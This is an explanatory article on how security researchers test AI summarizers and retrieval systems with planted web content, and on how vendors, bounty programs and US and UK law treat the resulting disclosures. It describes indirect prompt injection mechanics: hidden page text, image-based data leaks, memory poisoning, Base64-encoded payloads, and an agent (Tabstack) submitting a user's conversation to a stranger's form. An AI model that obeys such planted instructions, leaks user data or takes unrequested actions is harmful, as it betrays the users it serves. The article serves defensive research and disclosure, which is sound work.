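# Testing AI summarization and retrieval systems with planted content, and disclosing what is found

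## How summarization and retrieval systems fail, and what disclosure means

Summarizers and retrieval systems use a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, to read on a user's behalf. A summarizer condenses a web page, an email or a document. A retrieval system searches for documents and gives them to the model, which uses them to answer the user's question. Browsers, mail programs and search engines now include both.

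In either case, much of what reaches the model comes from people the user doesn't know, some of whom may want to steer the output. Security researchers test for this with planted content, which is text they put where the system will read it to see how it affects the output. When a test succeeds, the researcher knows something that could hurt other users and has to decide whom to tell, in what detail and when. Computer security has long-standing customs for that decision, called vulnerability disclosure, but they were developed for ordinary software and fit language models imperfectly.

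### From the page to the screen

When a user opens a web page and asks an AI product to summarize it, the product fetches the page from the website's server and extracts the text from the page's code. It combines this text with the user's request and the vendor's standing instructions, then sends everything to the model. The model generates a summary, which the product displays after converting any formatting codes into headings, links and pictures.

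Extraction is the first step that can go wrong. A page's code contains text that visitors don't see, such as comments, image descriptions and passages hidden by a style rule, and a crude extractor discards the styling but keeps the words. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that tests this step. The experimenters put clean pages and test pages (web pages made to carry planted content, in this case instructions) on GitHub Pages, a public hosting service. They loaded each page in an automated browser and saved both its full source and the text a visitor would see. Then they gave both versions to two models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B IT, with the same request for a one-paragraph summary. This design lets a tester distinguish an extraction failure from a weakness in the model. If planted text alters the summary of the source but not the summary of the visible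 text, a stricter extractor would have stopped it. But no extractor removes an instruction that visitors can see, and visibility is hard to compute because even white letters on a white background count as rendered text.

The joining step matters most because the model works from a single run of text, its context window. This contains the vendor's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's page, and nothing reliably marks which words carry authority. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the company behind the Brave browser, identifies this as the root cause of indirect prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection is text in outside content that a model follows as an instruction although the user did not write it. The payload is the part of the planted content meant to change the system's behavior, and the rest can be harmless. In *Not what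 you've signed up for* (2023), which set out the attack in detail, one payload was in the middle of a complete Wikipedia article.

Displaying the model's output creates another weakness. A link in a summary appears under the assistant's name in the vendor's interface, so the user has little reason to suspect that it came from somebody else's page. Remote images are worse because they load without a click. If planted content gets the model to write an image address that includes part of the conversation, the product sends that text to whoever runs the server when it requests the image. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists fifteen reports that the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published, one a day, in the first half of August 2025, and leaks through images recur in them. ChatGPT, for instance, checked image addresses against a list of approved domains, but the list included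 an entire cloud-storage domain where anyone can rent space and keep access logs.

Some products also give the model tools, which are functions for opening pages, filling in forms or running commands. Brave's researchers tested Mozilla's Tabstack, a cloud service through which AI agents use the web, by asking it to summarize a page they controlled and had seeded with invisible text. Tabstack went to a form on another site and submitted the user's message and the conversation history, without asking for confirmation or mentioning the hidden text. It produced no summary. Tabstack has an optional guardrail that constrains the agent, but it is off by default. The same team tested Cotypist, an autocomplete program for the Mac whose model runs entirely on the user's machine. Planted text in a local document changed its suggestions and could make them include the user's credentials. Running the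 model locally therefore did not prevent the injection, but the harm was smaller because Cotypist cannot act until the user presses a key to accept a suggestion.

### What retrieval adds

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system collects documents, extracts their text, usually cuts it into passages, and stores them in an index. When someone asks a question, the system ranks the stored passages by how well they seem to match it and gives the top few to the model. From there, it works the same way as a summarizer.

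A summarizer's user chooses the page, whereas a retrieval system selects pages by ranking them, so planted content has no effect until it ranks high enough to be retrieved for someone's question. The 2023 experiments included a two-stage attack on a synthetic search application built on GPT-4, in which the payload in the Wikipedia article worked together with a second payload tied to a particular search query. That query was a random-looking string that hardly any ordinary page would contain. The experiment therefore shows what can happen after a system retrieves a planted page, but not how often such a page would outrank ordinary pages for a real question.

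A retrieved page can also mislead without giving any instructions. If it states a falsehood and the model received no better source, the answer may repeat it. Making the model ignore stray instructions would not fix this problem. Testers can use the same behavior harmlessly by planting a marker, which is a unique string or invented fact. If the marker appears in the output, the planted content had an effect.

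### Three traditions of disclosure

A successful test gives the researcher a proof of concept, a demonstration that the weakness is real. Ideally, the demonstration does only what is needed to show this. Three traditions differ on what the researcher should do next.

Under private reporting, the finder tells only the vendor, and the vendor decides whether to tell anyone else. Supporters argue that attackers are less likely to exploit a flaw few people know about. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* adds that some finders are content with private notice to customers when the vendor can reach all of them, which is seldom practical for widely used software. (CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has mediated between finders and vendors since 1988.) It also notes that data on the outcomes of secrecy are hard to find because the cases are, by definition, hidden. According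 to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), most bug bounty programs, which pay for reports, still require private reporting. On HackerOne, a platform that runs such programs, one setting keeps a report private if the vendor's team doesn't act on a request to publish it. Historically, that kind of silence drove finders to the opposite extreme, full public disclosure.

Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, including the proof of concept, with little or no warning to the vendor. Its supporters want users to have the information they need to protect themselves, press the vendor or choose other products, and want other researchers to be able to reproduce the finding. But anyone who reads the publication can also use it to attack users who have no fix.

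Coordinated disclosure means reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it and agreeing when to publish. The period between the private report and publication is called the embargo, and is commonly 90 days. If the vendor stops answering or will not agree to a date, the finder may publish when the proposed embargo ends. The older name for this process is responsible disclosure. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects that name as too vague and too likely to turn a technical problem into an argument about good and bad conduct. CERT/CC considers the coordinated process the best balance between the public's right to know and the danger of telling attackers first. The process doesn't determine how much to publish, so a finder can still choose limited disclosure, which warns users but withholds the proof of concept or other technical details.

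Rehberger's August series tested that balance on AI products. He had reported the weaknesses privately, and Willison found that in an alarming number of cases the vendor had fixed nothing after 90 or 120 days. Willison's explanation is that fixing most of these weaknesses would have made the tools much less useful. If he is right, a longer embargo would not have produced fixes and earlier publication probably would not have either, so the failure of private notice is not a strong argument for full disclosure. Publishing still warned users, who were unlikely to get much other protection.

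### What the standard and the guide require

The formal reference is the international standard ISO/IEC 29147. ISO/IEC (2018) published the current edition in October 2018, and ISO/IEC (2020) carries the text over unchanged as a European standard. It covers how vendors receive, acknowledge and track reports, keep in touch with the person who sent them, and publish advisories, the notices that tell users about a weakness and its remedy. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the vendor's internal process, including triage, the first review of whether a report is valid, new and serious.

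The standard requires a vendor's public policy to include only a preferred way to make contact. The recommended elements include the scope (the products, weaknesses and test methods that the policy accepts), the expected contents of a report, and recognition for finders. Legal considerations and a disclosure timeline are optional. A safe harbor, a vendor's promise not to take legal action against research that follows its rules, would presumably count as a legal consideration. A vendor can therefore meet the standard's minimum for a policy without making this promise or giving a disclosure timeline.

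The standard sets no special requirements for reporters, so an amateur can report a vulnerability, and so can someone who was not the first to notice it. It also defines a vulnerability broadly, as any functional behavior that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy", so no coding error is necessary. A summarizer that sends a conversation to a stranger clearly fits this definition. One that gives a slanted summary fits only if the vendor accepts that its policy rules this out, and vendors differ on whether their policies do. The 2018 edition's scope mentions only vendors, but ISO/IEC registered a revision in October 2025 whose stated scope extends to anyone who practices disclosure.

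The CERT/CC guide gives both sides more practical advice. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017), in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, wrote the original, and CERT/CC now maintains it on the web, with an explicit disclaimer that it is not a standard. It asks finders to search in ways that minimize harm to others and to document their reports well. It asks vendors to presume that whoever took the trouble to write means well, and it advises everyone to avoid surprises. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the work by phase:

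| Phase | Finder or reporter | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds the vulnerability | No task |
| Reporting | Prepares the report and sends it to the vendor or a coordinator | Receives the report |
| Validation and prioritization | No task | Checks the report and ranks it against others |
| Remediation | Confirms the fix | Prepares patches, advice and workarounds |
| Public awareness | Publishes an advisory | Publishes an advisory |
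| Deployment | No task | No task, unless it also runs the software |

After the vendor says it has fixed the weakness, the finder retests it, repeating the original experiment to confirm the fix. An advisory may carry a CVE, a public identifier that lets different organizations track the same vulnerability. Two of the fifteen reports in Willison's list show a CVE, one for the Cursor code editor and one for GitHub Copilot.

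Brave's dealings with Mozilla followed this sequence closely. Brave reported the Tabstack weakness on May 13, 2026, and Mozilla confirmed it the next day. On June 1 Mozilla confirmed a fix, which Brave verified independently. On June 4 Brave told Mozilla about the coming publication and shared the relevant sections, which Mozilla agreed were accurate. The schedule for Cotypist was much shorter. Brave sent its makers a report on June 1, they confirmed it on June 2, and Brave notified them of the publication on June 4. Brave's timeline doesn't list a fix for Cotypist.

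### Four differences from ordinary bugs

Whether AI weaknesses need their own disclosure rules is an open question, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). The study examined 264 AI vendors' policies and found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for reports. Some hold that separate rules are unnecessary, because if planted text makes a product leak data, a traditional security goal has failed and the traditional process applies. Rehberger's series partly supports this view, since several of his attacks relied on conventional mistakes that a programmer can fix permanently, such as an overbroad list of approved domains or a faulty check on directory paths. The injection that triggers the attack is harder to fix.

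Much of the recent argument about disclosure concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts a user gives a model to get around its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Indirect injection is closer to the cases traditional disclosure was made for, because the user is the victim, but it differs from those cases in four ways.

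The same test can succeed on one run and fail on the next, because products usually choose the model's words partly at random and the surrounding context changes. Burges Salmon, a law firm, summarizes a test in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and succeeded about half the time. That attack chained conventional flaws to the hijacking of the agent, so the figure does not show how much of the uncertainty came from the model. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A vendor who tries three times will miss the weakness 12.5% of the time at *p* = 0.5 and 73% of the time at *p* = 0.1, and may then close a true report as impossible to reproduce.

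A hosted product can also change during testing. Someone who studies an installed program can keep the old version and run it again, but the vendor of a web service may replace the model, the extractor or the standing instructions at any time without notice. These changes often benefit users. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* observes that providers of hosted software can often get a fix to most customers quickly, and OpenAI deployed its fixes for the ChatGPT Agent weaknesses within one business day. However, they also make the researcher's results harder to interpret. If a payload works on Monday and fails on Friday, the cause may be a deliberate fix, an unrelated update or chance.

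A vendor who trains a model or sets a filter against one payload may stop that wording but not a paraphrase, whereas an ordinary patch stops an attack by removing the faulty code it depends on. In the 2023 experiments, an injection succeeded even with its payload encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of seemingly meaningless characters. Rehberger also used the same attack against different vendors' products, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use in October 2024 and the coding agent OpenHands in August 2025. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that AI failures may transfer between models and systems, so a report to a single company can leave others exposed. In an extreme case, CERT/CC published a note on a weakness shared by all classifiers trained with gradient descent, a standard machine-learning method, and could not identify the responsible vendor. *FLARE-AI* (2026) likewise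 finds that the existing disclosure system lacks precedents for many machine-learning cases.

Brave holds that nobody can fully solve indirect prompt injection within the current architecture of language models, even though its own retest had confirmed Mozilla's fix. The fix dealt with a reported case, but the architecture still mixes trusted and untrusted text. Vendors can do better than block particular wordings by limiting what the product can do after the model reads the payload. A product that never loads remote images closes that channel regardless of the payload's wording, and an agent that lacks permission to submit forms cannot submit one. These limits make the product less capable, which Willison saw as the obstacle to fixing the reported flaws that remained open.

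Finally, the proof of concept is plain text. Limited disclosure works for ordinary software because rebuilding an exploit from a partial description takes skill and time, and users can install the fix in the meantime. The Tabstack payload was a few sentences of everyday English, which anyone who can edit a web page can copy. Planted instructions are already on the open web, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) surveys their prevalence. Even printing one as an example carries some risk, because somebody may ask an assistant to summarize the article that quotes it.

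## Finding out whether the vendor accepts the weakness

A researcher who plans to test a summarizer should read the vendor's disclosure policy before writing any planted content. The policy sets out which weaknesses the vendor will consider, whether it pays for them and where to send a report. It can also affect the test's design. For example, if a vendor accepts only attacks that work at least half the time, the researcher will need results from repeated trials, not just one screenshot of a success.

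### What 264 vendors' policies contain

For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh collected AI vendors' policies. They took the product lists that Gartner, a market research company, publishes for nine AI-related categories and grouped the products by company. This gave them 264 vendors, from makers of large models to providers of data-analysis platforms. They looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files (where websites list their security contacts), on three bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the vendor's own site.

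Ninety-six vendors (36%) had no channel for reports. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 vendors gave little more than a contact address. The researchers may have missed a channel at some of the 96, but they expect that anyone trying to report a weakness would also have trouble finding it.

The team sorted the text of the remaining 168 policies into 15 standard elements, such as scope, prohibited actions and safe harbor. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. For those 48, the team split the relevant passages into 422 units and labeled each by theme. Two researchers independently labeled the same 100 units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, which indicates strong agreement after correcting for chance. One of them then labeled the rest. The policy data end in August 2025.

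Vendors whose policies mentioned AI also promised more in general. Of those policies, 67% offered some form of safe harbor and 65% committed to a response time, compared with 18% and 31% of the policies that didn't mention AI. The difference probably reflects which companies have experienced security teams. It can still help a researcher choose what to test, although a safe harbor binds only the vendor that offers it.

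The researchers also counted how often policies named particular weaknesses as in or out of scope:

| Weakness | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization flaws | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

These counts give acceptance rates of 45% for harmful output and 14% for hallucination. The paper's text is inconsistent on both rates, listing 42% for harmful output in one place and 17% for hallucination in another.

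Of the 264 vendors in the sample, 10 (fewer than 4%) expressly accepted prompt injection and 4 excluded it. The count doesn't separate injection by a user from injection through a web page, the distinction that matters most for a summarizer. The clearest pattern is that vendors accept a weakness more readily when it is described by what the attacker gains. None excluded unauthorized access to data. A researcher whose planted content exposes a user's email therefore has a stronger case under "data access" than under "prompt injection", even though both labels fit.

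The study divides the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors (17%) tell researchers what to do with AI findings. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mozilla, explain their categories and encourage reports. Another 29 add AI items to their existing lists, and eight offer an unpaid side channel such as an email address. The 115 silent vendors (44%) accept reports but have not updated their policies for AI. The 103 restrictive vendors (39%) are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports. The boundaries are approximate, since the proactive vendors and the seven refusers total 53, more than the 48 vendors that the study counts as mentioning AI.

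A vendor may accept reports of AI vulnerabilities even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor's policy didn't, but the company had patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Of the vendors whose policies didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, 49 used bounty platforms that had added AI categories to their submission forms, so a researcher could file a report without knowing whether it would count. A company's policy can also be narrower than its own research. Brave's team reported the Tabstack weakness to Mozilla, but Brave told outside researchers that "AI misuse" and "issues with models" were not valid vulnerabilities in its own products.

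### The current rules at four vendors

Three of the largest vendors have changed their programs since the period covered by the study's data. They still decide what to accept mostly by whether an attack leaks data or takes an action.

Google (2023) published a table of AI reports that it would and would not reward. The table excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, and issues Google already knew about. Researchers could still submit a flaw missing from the table if it met the program's general qualifications. In October 2025 the company launched a separate reward program for AI products, after two of its staff conceded that the scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The most serious of the new program's eight categories covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact",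 and another covers data leaks.

Indirect prompt injection is clearly in scope when it has one of those results. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's qualifying examples, an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek reports top rewards of $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for leaking sensitive data.

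A summary that is merely false resembles neither example. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate the AI program, distinguish security vulnerabilities from abuse risks. A vulnerability needs a fix, while an abuse risk is "often inherent to product features" and needs protection against exploitation at scale. A planted falsehood might count as an abuse risk. One panel now reviews both kinds of report and awards the higher sum, so the researcher no longer has to guess which label pays better.

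The study classed OpenAI as a side-channel vendor. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that directly covers third-party prompt injection (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, provided the behavior is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The named products are OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Agent and similar agentic products, so a summarizer without tools may fall outside the list. However, OpenAI's safety and security teams can move a report between their two bounties.

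The threshold is harder to apply than it looks because OpenAI doesn't specify a number of runs. In a test of ten runs, a payload that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one that works 50% of the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. The government team's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which succeeded about half the time, would be very close to the threshold. The threshold is also a poor measure of the danger to the public, since a payload that works on one request in ten would affect about 100 people if 1,000 asked for a summary of the page. The threshold does help the vendor's reviewers, who need to see the attack work before they can fix it.

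OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, although it sometimes runs private, invitation-based campaigns for particular kinds of jailbreak. It may consider other flaws case by case if they provide a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report of a false summary is most likely to be accepted this way, especially if the researcher can point to a specific fix.

Microsoft rates the severity of prompt injection by its result. An attack is Critical if it takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf without any interaction from them, and Important if the user has to click at least once. The classification doesn't specify whether asking for a summary counts as an interaction. It lists influence over the generated output as a separate impact.

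Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of its assistant, pays for weaknesses graded Moderate or higher. It excludes prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. The weakness must work on the latest version of the product, but Microsoft requires no minimum success rate. "Inference manipulation", the class that contains prompt injection, pays $250 to $8,000, while information disclosure pays up to $12,000. A report that qualifies for both earns the higher award, so a researcher who finds a leak should report it as information disclosure.

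Microsoft excludes content problems from the bounty but accepts reports of them through the same portal, under the heading "AI derived harm". Its list of concerns includes false, misleading or incomplete output created with intent to deceive, which describes a summary distorted by planted text fairly well. Microsoft does not give these reports a severity rating. A bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, open only to participants in an event in February and March 2026, explicitly excluded content that appeared "inaccurate, factually incorrect, or offensive".

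Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so anyone who finds a weakness in Copilot has to work out whether the model or the surrounding product failed. A reasonable first check is to send the same page text directly to the model. If the model follows the planted instructions there too, both companies may need to know, because Microsoft still controls what Copilot does with the model's output.

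Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 7, 2026 cover only vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which can be reported by email instead. The rules don't mention prompt injection. A false summary seems to be excluded as a problem with the model's response, but a data leak or an unwanted action could qualify if the finder can trace it to the product's code. Anthropic sets no minimum success rate, but it requires a working proof of concept and steps detailed enough to reproduce the result. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and offers a safe harbor.

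Anthropic's older *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and gives a different address for safety problems. Read literally, this exclusion could rule out any test with planted content. Anthropic has since closed the older reporting program on HackerOne and sent researchers to the bounty, so the bounty's newer rules are the better guide. A careful researcher would still ask before testing, using the address Anthropic gives for such questions. Anthropic also runs a separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which researchers apply to join, for universal jailbreaks that work across many different requests.

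A dated copy of the rules is worth keeping because the rules can change. Microsoft revised its Copilot program 15 times between its launch in October 2023 and April 2026, and Anthropic applies the policy in effect when the finder disclosed the vulnerability.

### When the vendor already knows

Vendors commonly refuse to pay for weaknesses they already know about. This rule could exclude reports of indirect prompt injection, which every vendor knows about. Google's 2023 table contained this exclusion. Microsoft's is broader, covering any pattern of vulnerability for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Anthropic warns that it will probably close reports about bypassing the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, as duplicates while it works on a general fix.

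GitHub lists prompt injection among its ineligible submissions and mentions hidden instructions in comments and repository files. For its coding agent, however, it does want reports that show the agent reaching something outside its assigned repository, or its changes being merged without the required review. The same approach makes sense with other vendors. If a report shows only that a model followed a stranger's text, the vendor is likely to reply that it already knew. Identifying the permission or display feature that allowed the text to cause harm gives the vendor something new to check.

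A finder whose report falls outside a vendor's scope may also consider selling the finding to an outside buyer. 0DIN, an independent bounty program, accepts findings on other companies' models and products, including Claude for Chrome and several versions of Google's Gemini. But selling a finding there can conflict with the vendor's terms. Anthropic asks researchers not to share details of a vulnerability with any third party until it gives written permission, so someone who wants to keep Anthropic's safe harbor should get that permission first.

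### Five findings under four sets of rules

Suppose a researcher has tested one summarizer in five ways and wants to know which results each vendor would accept. The answers below are interpretations of the published rules, and a vendor could decide differently.

| Finding | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page flatters itself in its own summary | Unlikely | No | Unlikely; report as a content issue | No; use the email address |
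| A page changes the answer about another subject | Unclear | Case by case | Unclear; may be a content issue | Probably not; use the email address |
| A summary shows a false alert with a link | Unclear | Case by case | Depends on what the click does | Probably not; use the email address |
| Displaying a summary sends data out | Yes | Yes, at a 50% success rate | Yes | Probably |
| A summary request triggers an action | Yes, if it alters an account or data | Yes, if harmful and at a 50% success rate | Yes, if privileged | Probably |

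The flattering page is the weakest case to bring to a vendor. Companies already praise themselves in visible text, and a faithful summary may repeat that praise. To show that the planted content changed the summary, the researcher needs to have the system summarize the same page without it and compare the results. Even then, the harm is that the user forms a slightly too favorable opinion of a page they chose to read.

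The second finding is more serious because the user is asking about something else, perhaps a competitor's product, and has no reason to suspect the earlier page. How the vendor treats it may depend on where the influence is stored. If the influence ends when the page leaves the model's context window, the result looks like a content problem. If the page changes what the assistant remembers between conversations, the researcher can argue that it altered the user's data, which brings the finding closer to Google's most serious category. Microsoft calls this memory poisoning and warns that attackers can deliver it through hidden instructions in documents or through links that open an assistant with a prefilled prompt.

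For the false alert, the link matters more than the wording. If the link leads to a page that asks for a password, the summary has helped with a deception, but no data has left the product. Anthropic's rules exclude social engineering, including phishing, and Microsoft excludes attacks that need unlikely user actions. If the link's address contains part of the user's conversation, a click sends that text to the attacker, and Microsoft rates this Important on its scale. Under OpenAI's case-by-case rule, the researcher could propose that summaries show every link's full destination or omit links.

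The last two findings fit the rules best because a reviewer can observe what the user loses. The image leaks Rehberger kept finding belong in the fourth row, and a Microsoft reviewer who didn't count the request for a summary as an interaction would grade such a leak Critical. Tabstack fits both rows because it submitted a form and sent the conversation with it. A report of a triggered action still needs to explain the harm. If an agent opens a harmless page, that proves the planted content controlled it, but OpenAI asks for a harmful action, and for unlisted kinds of agent behavior it wants "plausible and material harm".

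Rules like these give researchers an incentive to go further than they need to. Someone who has made a summary display a marker may try to obtain real data because the marker alone won't qualify. Anthropic's conditions forbid attacking other people's accounts or exploiting a weakness beyond the minimum needed to prove it. Researchers can usually meet these requirements by using their own accounts and invented data. A made-up customer record that leaves a test account demonstrates the same leak as a real one.

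### Why vendors refuse, and how researchers answer

Vendors that exclude AI findings often argue that the model is behaving as expected. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* counts seven that gave this reason, including Skyscanner, which called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". The Edinburgh researchers illustrate the position with a spell-checker, which nobody expects to stop correcting the spelling of an abusive letter. The comparison works well for jailbreaks, in which the user wants the bad output. Google similarly objects that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Neither argument applies easily to planted content, because the person who gets the bad summary didn't write the instruction or ask for its result.

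Eight vendors objected that the impact was too small to demonstrate. Amazon saw "no clear application security impact" in some of these issues. Researchers can partly answer this objection with the study's comparison to real incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation together accounted for 41% of the 319 incidents involving the sampled vendors between 2011 and 2024, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which favors visible failures, and its misinformation category isn't limited to planted text. The figures therefore show that false output causes public trouble, but not how much of it comes from indirect injection.

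Microsoft takes misleading output seriously outside its bounty. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes the company's warning that injected text can change how an assistant interprets information while the result still looks reliable. Microsoft's guidance tells organizations how to detect this before it affects their decisions. The two positions are compatible, since a bounty pays for specific flaws and monitoring deals with the ones that remain. But a vendor that advises customers to watch for distorted summaries can't easily claim that such summaries have no impact.

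Five vendors cited poor reproducibility, and Meta excluded behavior that "cannot consistently be reproduced". OpenAI's 50% rule weakens the case for excluding all such behavior, because it shows that a vendor can accept a weakness that fails on some runs, provided the researcher reports how many times they tried and how many times it worked.

Only two vendors objected that the weakness can't be patched, but this objection is the hardest to answer. OpenAI wrote that problems with models "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". GitHub made a related argument, accepting a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. The Edinburgh researchers reply that such vendors are in effect admitting that they ship products they can never fix, or at least not directly. They note a more hopeful approach at Anthropic, which expanded its bounty in the belief that safeguards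 would improve with attention. When the weakness involves planted content, a researcher can often avoid the argument by proposing a fix outside the model.

A summary that is simply false may have no such fix. For these cases, the Edinburgh researchers argue that vendors should give people somewhere to report content problems, track the trends, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They don't argue that vendors should bring these problems into scope.

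## Legal permission and duties to people outside the test

A vendor may accept reports of a kind of weakness and still object to how someone found it. Permission to test depends on the vendor's disclosure policy, its terms of service and the computer-misuse laws of the countries involved, and these can conflict. For example, a company's terms may forbid any attempt to bypass a product's safeguards while its bounty page offers to pay people for doing so.

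The terms of service are a contract that usually includes a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the product. A company that finds a breach can close the account or sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that the terms of the leading ones prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, after he investigated whether its image generator plagiarized. This informal evidence comes from the researchers' own circle, omits most details to protect the people involved, and leaves out anyone who was too worried to start testing.

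A safe harbor in the disclosure policy is supposed to settle the conflict in the researcher's favor, but not every vendor offers one, and the wording varies. IBM (2025) closely follows the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith research, but adds IBM to the list of those the researcher must try not to harm. This raises the question of whether bad publicity counts as harm. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so the researcher's protection depended on the company's judgment.

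### What American prosecutors will and won't charge

The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the authorization they have, and it lets the injured party sue. In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use the results primarily to make that class of product or its users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research.

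Under the policy, breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. The department's examples include creating fictional accounts on rental websites and using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them. Someone who opens a test account under an invented name and asks a summarizer to read their own page is in much the same position. The comparison does not extend to using planted content to read another customer's mail. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* quotes the policy's example of a chargeable case, in which a person who is allowed to use only one account on a service enters somebody else's. Prosecutors must show that the person knew the access was unauthorized, and a written warning can help them do so. A vendor's letter telling a researcher to stop may therefore change the legal position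 even if the test stays the same.

Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) describes one exception for contracts, under which prosecutors may still charge someone who breaks an agreement that bars all access to particular files, folders or accounts, as opposed to one that restricts what they may be used for.

All of this describes how one department intends to use its discretion. The statute didn't change, and researchers gained no new rights. A vendor can still bring a civil claim, and many states have their own computer-crime laws that prosecutors and companies can use regardless of federal policy. A civil claim is a realistic threat. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking. The definition of good faith is also vague where researchers would most want it to be precise. According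 to Mondaq's analysis, it is unclear whether "solely" rules out a secondary motive, such as a bounty or a publication, and whether merely seeing confidential data is a harm that the researcher had to avoid.

The policy leaves another gap for AI products because it protects research into *security* flaws. A summary that leaks a conversation is a security flaw, but one that repeats a planted falsehood may not be, for the same reason that vendors exclude it from their bounties. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Her company has asked the department for guidance on this.

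Copyright law is the smaller worry. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, and AI researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption. The Office refused in October 2024 because the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to one of its officials, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, prompt injection, jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits do not by themselves breach section 1201. Under the CFAA, however, a researcher who opens a new account after a ban would have to explain why the ban was not the kind of written warning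 that shows knowledge. The next round of exemptions is open, with first comments due on December 7, 2026, according to the US Copyright Office, and anything granted would run from October 2027.

### The United Kingdom and Belgium

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access an offense and contains no defense for research in the public interest. Authorization depends on the consent of the person entitled to control access to the system, so a vendor's published policy matters more in Britain than in a country where the statute protects researchers.

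Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that on December 3, 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged a statutory defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they comply with certain safeguards. In February 2026 he said the review was still under way, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records that the day after that answer, an opposition spokesman argued for an amendment requiring the government to review the need for a defense within twelve months. By May the government had put reform into its National Security Bill. Campaigners quoted by Computer Weekly welcomed this but said they would judge it by whether the text gave researchers a clear and workable defense. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that researchers had hoped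 for a legal safe harbor and that the proposal was "much narrower". Until a defense takes effect, a researcher in Britain needs the vendor's consent and should keep a copy of it.

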